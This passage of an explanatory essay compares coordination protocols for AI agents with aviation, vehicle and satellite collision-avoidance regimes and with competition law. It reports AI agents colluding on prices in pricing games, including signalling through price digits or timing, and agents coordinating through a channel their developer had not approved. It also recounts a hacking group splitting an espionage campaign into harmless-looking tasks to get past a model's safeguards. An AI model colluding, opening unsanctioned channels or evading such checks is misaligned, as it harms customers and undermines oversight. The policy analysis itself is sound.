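When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In a version without direct communication, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because competing sellers with equal costs might also charge the same price. The markup over wholesale would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic's article doesn't report it for this version.

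A made-up example shows why public prices can be enough for sellers to collude. Three sellers pay 10 for a product, charge 15, and share 30 customers equally, so each earns 50 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all 30 customers and earns 149.70. If its rivals then drop to 10 for the rest of the game, nobody earns anything more. The cut therefore pays only if fewer than three rounds remain, counting the current one. The sellers don't need to discuss keeping the price at 15, because each can see on the board whether the others have cut theirs.

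Similar results predate language models. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Collusion isn't guaranteed, though. In another of Anthropic's games, agents that could communicate all defected at the same time, which hurt them all.

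Agents may also create a channel when they don't have one. In a 2026 evaluation that Anderson describes, OpenAI agents coordinated through a channel the company had not approved.

### The same message can prevent a clash or divide a market

Communication that helps agents avoid conflict can also help them collude. In the first round of the pricing game, one agent told its rivals that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". The same offer would be a sensible way for coding agents to avoid conflicts, much like working in separate files, but when sellers divide up customers this way, the customers lose the benefit of competition.

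The difference is who bears the cost. If two agents agree on who uses a test machine first, nobody outside the arrangement is likely to suffer. If they agree on a price, customers pay for it. So whether a type of information is safe to share depends on what the agents are doing with it:

| Information | How it prevents clashes | How it can help collusion | A safer form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
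| Which slot is taken | Agents avoid double bookings | Rivals can learn whom another seller is meeting | Show that the slot is taken, but not by whom |
| Planned purchases | Agents stay within a shared budget | Competing buyers can agree not to bid against each other | The host checks the total and keeps each plan private |
| Future prices | Little benefit | Sellers can signal an increase and see who follows | Leave it out of the protocol |
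| A lasting identity | Agents learn whom to trust | Colluders can recognise partners and punish defectors | Pseudonyms that only an auditor can link |

### Would a small vocabulary and public logs help?

One possible remedy is to limit agents to a few fixed messages, as TCAS does, and to record everything in a public log. A fixed vocabulary would have prevented the explicit agreement in the pricing game, since "do not take this slot" can't express a minimum price. Idowu and colleagues also recommend limiting messages to what the task needs.

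But the agents in the second version of the game could only set prices, not send messages, and a price can carry a signal. There are 1,000 possible prices between 10.00 and 19.99, so the last two digits of a seller's price could carry a code. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might also communicate through the timing or order of their actions. A small vocabulary is therefore a much better defence against prompt injection than against collusion.

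Public logs could make collusion easier, because a cartel lasts only if its members can detect cheating, and they could use a public log to do so. Idowu and colleagues give the example of container shipping companies that signalled future price increases through public announcements. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. An intent message about a future price would closely resemble those announcements.

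Auditors could instead see the full log immediately, while competitors see only totals or delayed records. In the example above, a price cut that rivals learned of only after five rounds would earn 748.50 and pay off whenever fewer than 15 rounds remained. The delay would probably matter less in practice, because rivals would notice that their sales had disappeared. Customers also need current prices, and an agent acting as a customer could pass them on to a seller.

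Delay doesn't work for deconfliction, because an agent has to know that a file is in use before editing it. The host can instead refuse a conflicting edit or booking without revealing everyone else's plans.

Whoever reads the log has to examine the agents' actions together. Anderson describes how a hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. An auditor who examined one agent at a time could similarly miss a cartel in which each seller's prices looked reasonable.

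### What competition law can contribute

Idowu and colleagues adapt several other tools from competition authorities to AI agents. The most promising for a protocol change how a market works. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a cartel member can secretly undercut the agreed price and win before its partners find out. A host could likewise collect bids for scarce computing time privately and announce only the result. This works best for occasional sales, because frequent auctions with published results would let bidders watch one another.

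Mixing different models may also help. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which collusion among LLM agents declined when there were more agents and their algorithms were more varied. However, variety also makes harmless conventions harder to establish, as the two ambulance-driving models showed. A shared calendar might therefore work best if all its users ran the same model, though a market would be safer with sellers running different ones.

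Penalties work in some simulations. In one that Idowu and colleagues describe, simple pricing programs colluded less as the penalty for charging above the market average grew, and almost stopped colluding when it was large. Outside a simulation, an operator can copy a banned agent, change it slightly and register it as new. The penalty would therefore have to fall on the operator, and it would work only if the operator couldn't easily get a new credential.

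Leniency programmes encourage cartel members to confess by granting immunity to the first one that does. In a European case against truck makers, MAN reported the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A platform could offer agents a similar deal, but they might make false accusations or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. Agents that coordinated only by watching a listings board might have no agreement to confess.

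It may also be hard to tell whether the agents colluded. Copies of one model with the same costs and instructions could all choose 14.99 without responding to each other. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying the episode with communication altered or removed to see whether the pattern persists. Hiding the listings board would test whether the agents were reacting to one another's prices. If they still chose 14.99, an auditor would need some other estimate of the competitive price to tell whether customers were overpaying, and in a new market there may not be one.

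## Who sets the rules, and why would rival operators adopt them?

Competition authorities can punish companies that never agreed to their rules, but no authority yet has that power over coordination between AI agents. Rival operators will therefore adopt a protocol only if it benefits them or someone makes them. Airlines had to adopt collision-avoidance protocols and carmakers almost had to, while satellite operators mostly make private agreements.

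### How TCAS became compulsory

For years the FAA wanted industry to develop collision avoidance voluntarily. It changed its approach after an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in August 1986, eight years after a similar collision over San Diego. "We're going to force the issue," the agency's head told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

Congress passed a law in December 1987, and the resulting rule, FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), gave airlines until the end of 1991 to install the system on aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats. Many commenters wanted to wait for the results of trials on ordinary flights. In the only completed trial, two United Airlines aircraft flew 2,066 hours and received 68 resolution advisories, about one every 30 hours. The FAA replied that the law allowed no later date. Congress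 soon allowed more time, and FAA's *TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) revised the deadlines.

Most foreign commenters objected that the United States was acting before ICAO had agreed on international standards. The FAA still applied the deadline to foreign airliners flying in the United States, so foreign airlines had to comply if they wanted access to the American market.

The rule let manufacturers design their own units, except for the logic that coordinates one aircraft with another. Any later change to the avoidance software also needed the FAA's approval. Companies could therefore compete on displays, size and price, but all their units had to interpret "do not climb" the same way.

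Today, RTCA and EUROCAE set that logic through committees. According to Katz and colleagues, the members include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions. Regulators then issue instructions for building the units before they approve any installation.

International approval is slow. ICAO's technical commission first reviewed the ACAS X standard in March 2020, and 51 countries and six international organisations replied to the consultation. The standard applied from November 2022, 32 months after that review. ICAO treats member countries that don't respond to an amendment as consenting, and only a majority of members can block it. A country that doesn't follow a standard has to tell ICAO how its rules differ, so that others know what to expect.

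ICAO's standard allows ACAS X but doesn't require it, although simulations suggested it would reduce near-collisions by about 20% compared with TCAS. Here too, the call for a mandate followed a fatal accident. US accident investigators first recommended one to the FAA after the January 2025 collision over Washington, The Air Current reports.

AI agents may never have an accident like the 1986 midair collision over Cerritos, California, which led Congress to require collision-avoidance systems on airliners. Thousands of lost edits and double bookings could cost more than one dramatic failure but put less pressure on legislators, especially if each company sees only its own losses.

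### A car mandate overtaken by events

In January 2017 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed requiring all new light vehicles to have radios that broadcast basic safety messages. It based the proposal on a short-range technology called DSRC. Carmakers could have used another technology, but only if it could communicate with DSRC.

Most organisations that commented supported a mandate, while many individuals worried about privacy and cybersecurity. But a rival technology based on mobile phone networks, C-V2X, was gaining support. In November 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio spectrum, gave 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for vehicle communication to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. It also began moving the remaining spectrum to C-V2X. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, giving the new technology and the spectrum decision as its reasons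 (Federal Register, 2023).

A year later the FCC adopted final rules for C-V2X and gave users of the older radios about two years, until around the end of 2026, to stop transmitting. The rules settle which radio American cars should use, but they don't require anyone to install one.

NHTSA had authority over the cars but not over the spectrum they needed. A regulator that required AI agents to announce their plans could face the same difficulty if the companies that run code hosts or calendars changed how agents connect to those services.

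### Who moves when two satellites get too close?

Satellites have no equivalent of air traffic control. The US military tracks them and warns operators of close approaches, but the operators decide which satellite moves. If two operators both move their satellites without telling each other, they can make a collision more likely, like two aircraft that both climb.

In March 2021, NASA announced an agreement with SpaceX that settled in advance whose spacecraft would move to avoid a collision. Under the *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* (2021), SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which avoid collisions automatically, move out of the way while NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths. If a Starlink satellite can't manoeuvre, NASA may have to move instead. Each side promises only "reasonable efforts", and the agreement creates no new grounds for a legal claim.

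This works like a tie-break, except that the same party always gives way. It is simple for two organisations, but 100 operators would need 4,950 agreements to cover every pair.

SpaceX and its competitor OneWeb had to decide who would move by email and phone. On 30 March 2021, according to OneWeb, the US military estimated that one satellite from each company would pass about 60 metres apart on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of collision. SpaceX (2021) later gave regulators its account of what followed:

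| Date | What happened, according to SpaceX |
| --- | --- |
| 1 April | OneWeb emails SpaceX about the warning, and SpaceX replies that its satellite can manoeuvre |
| 2 April, first call | SpaceX offers to move, but both companies agree to wait for better data |
| 2 April, second call | OneWeb needs more time to plan a manoeuvre and decides not to wait, so it asks SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance, and SpaceX does |
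| 3 April | OneWeb moves its satellite, and the two pass more than a kilometre apart |

The companies disagreed about why SpaceX had switched the system off. A OneWeb official told *The Wall Street Journal* that SpaceX had said it couldn't do anything to avoid a collision. SpaceX told the FCC that OneWeb had requested the change, that the risk had been too low to require a manoeuvre, and that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. SpaceNews reports that OneWeb denied making that offer and stood by its account.

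The same official had earlier told *The Verge* that SpaceX disabled the system so OneWeb could manoeuvre safely, which fits SpaceX's account better. But the detailed chronology comes from SpaceX, and the companies were disputing SpaceX's licence at the time. A neutral log of their messages could have settled who asked for what.

*Starlink and OneWeb have their first avoidance maneuver with each other's constellations* (2021) reports that a US Space Force official praised the companies for sharing data and called this "the art of the possible" without global regulation.

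Operators can't coordinate the current volume of avoidance manoeuvres by phone. SpaceX (2026) reports 207,152 in the six months to May 2026, more than 1,100 a day. Outside agreements to share the work, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. This comparison somewhat overstates SpaceX's contribution, because its satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the usual threshold is 1 in 10,000. Many of its manoeuvres would therefore seem unnecessary to other operators.

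Some of the agreements divide responsibility by time. The operator of a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits has the first opportunity to move it, and SpaceX takes over as the encounter gets closer. The companies don't have to call each other each time, and SpaceX can still act if the first manoeuvre fails.

However, agreements don't help with operators that share nothing. SpaceX says it encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026 and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). It counted about 164,000 close approaches over six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre.

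The US government is building a civilian service that could make sharing easier. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Overview Presentation* (2026) describes checks every four hours for close approaches, quick checks of proposed manoeuvres, and a directory of operators' contacts. The service had 70 pilot users by August 2026, according to *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026). Oktenli argues that operators need a common way to state who has accepted the duty to move and when that duty expires, but don't need one global risk threshold.

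### What does the first adopter gain?

Suppose a fraction *p* of vehicles has some safety equipment, and vehicles meet at random. Both vehicles have it in *p*² of meetings, and at least one has it in 1 − (1 − *p*)² of meetings. If 10% of vehicles are equipped, those shares are 1% and 19%.

| Vehicles equipped | Meetings where both are equipped | Meetings where at least one is |
| --- | --- | --- |
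| 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% |

Messages between cars help only in the meetings in the middle column. TCAS helps in those in the last column, provided that the other aircraft has an altitude-reporting transponder. The first car with a V2X radio has no other car to exchange messages with, although it may receive messages from traffic lights. The first airliner with TCAS cuts its risk of a near-collision about 8-fold. Based on simulations by Espindle and colleagues, its average risk ratio would improve only from 12.3% to 11.2% if a tenth of other aircraft then installed TCAS. An airline's reason to buy TCAS therefore depends little on what other airlines do.

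Airborne collision avoidance depends on transponders, so in the 1987 law Congress also directed the FAA to require altitude-reporting transponders in certain airspace. The requirement covered private pilots who flew there.

Some operators benefit from other operators' collision-avoidance equipment without installing their own. The United States at first exempted cargo aircraft from the TCAS requirement, partly because so many of the passenger aircraft they met already had it. The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* extended the requirement to cargo aircraft after cargo traffic grew.

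### Which case do AI agents resemble?

Different parts of an agent protocol create different incentives. Like TCAS, checking whether a file has changed before saving it protects even the first user who adopts it. The check works whether the change came from a person, an old script or an agent with no protocol, as long as the host records a new version. TCAS similarly detects aircraft that lack TCAS, as long as they have a working transponder.

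Intent messages are more like V2X. An agent that announces which function it will change gains little if no other agent reads the announcement.

Being the first to adopt a yielding rule can be worse than being the first to adopt V2X. The buyer of a radio that no other car can hear loses only the price of the radio, but an agent that yields to rivals that never yield can lose what its user wanted. Few operators would volunteer to yield first without protection from the host.

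The *p*² calculation assumes that adopters are spread at random, but software agents can adopt a protocol in one place first. Suppose a tenth of all agents adopt it and they all work in the same repository, where nobody else works. The protocol then covers every meeting there and about 10% of meetings overall, instead of the 1% that *p*² gives. A code host could bring this about by making the protocol a condition of access, as the United States did for foreign airlines.

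A large developer also has a reason to adopt a protocol before its rivals do, because its agents will sometimes meet each other. If one company's agents make up 40% of the total and agents meet at random, 16% of meetings are between two of its own. But a protocol designed by one large company may favour that company, so competitors may refuse it.

### Agent standards and identity

The two best-known agent protocols now belong to neutral organisations. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Block founded within the Linux Foundation. Competitors can adopt the protocols more easily because no single company can change them at will. But these foundations can't compel anyone to use a protocol, and both protocols mainly standardise how agents connect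 rather than which agent gives way.

Governments have started with security and identity. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on how organisations should identify them and control what they may do. Engineers have submitted drafts on agents to the IETF, which publishes many internet standards. One, the Agent Name Service, would give each agent a name, linked to credentials, that others can look up. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and anyone can submit one, so a draft doesn't show that the IETF has endorsed it.

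An operator can easily replace a banned agent, so identifying the agent isn't enough. Reid and colleagues argue that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider set of shared systems. Some would link an agent to the person or company responsible for it. Others would let agents make commitments that they can't easily break, or keep their traffic separate so that problems are easier to contain. Still others would report incidents or undo an agent's actions. Most of these systems need cooperation from companies that may gain little by going first. A separate channel for agents, for example, has little value until many services use it, although a bank that can reverse an agent's payment protects its own customers immediately.

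### Who could enforce a rule?

The owner of a shared resource is in the best position to set the rules, because it can refuse conflicting actions. But it can enforce those rules only on its own service, and a competing host might attract users with looser rules for their agents.

Model developers can influence agents on many services at once because a few companies supply the most capable models. These companies could train their models to respect a stop message, or refuse service to operators who repeatedly ignore one. They have less control over models that anyone can download and modify. They also can't see everything that happens on a host's server, so they may not know when an agent has broken a rule.

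Insurers could charge less for agents that follow a tested protocol. To set a fair price, they would need records of how often agents clash and how much those clashes cost, which are scarce. Insurance also changes behaviour only if operators expect to pay for the harm their agents cause. When the FAA required TCAS, it refused to protect airlines from liability claims or grant pilots blanket immunity for following or ignoring an advisory. An agent protocol would need to specify who pays when a user loses money because an agent obeyed a false stop message.

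Only the state can impose a rule that hosts, developers and operators would all rather not have. It could require large platforms to keep logs and operators to register, without writing the protocol. But a national regulator may struggle to enforce its rules on an agent run from abroad unless the agent uses a service in the regulator's jurisdiction. For agents that meet on the open internet, Reid and colleagues expect any governance to come from several bodies, each with partial authority.

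### The case for waiting

A standard written now could solve the wrong problem. The industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and organisations were still working out what agents were useful for. Agents did meet by accident in documents, calendars and codebases, but the services hosting these can already check for conflicts.

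The earlier histories also show that regulators can misjudge what a technology will need. If NHTSA had finalized its mandate in 2017, carmakers might have spent years installing radios that the FCC was about to make obsolete, though the FCC might have been less willing to reassign the spectrum if millions of cars had been using it. The 1987 law required TCAS II to be upgradable to TCAS III, which was meant to advise turns as well as climbs and descents but never entered service. In 1989 the FAA thought it neither necessary nor appropriate to make pilots follow advisories. Two aircraft later collided over Überlingen after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of its advisory.

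Waiting also has drawbacks. Companies build products around incompatible formats, which gives each a reason to resist the others' formats. People may be harmed in the meantime. One critic of the TCAS rule claimed that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while the FAA developed TCAS instead of approving an older system. The FAA answered that government auditors had investigated his allegations twice and found no basis for them.

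Regulators can start with a narrow standard. ACAS X changed how each unit chooses its advisory but kept TCAS's coordination messages. A first standard for AI agents could likewise define what a claim on a file means, when it expires and who is responsible for it, and let each developer decide how its agents plan their work.
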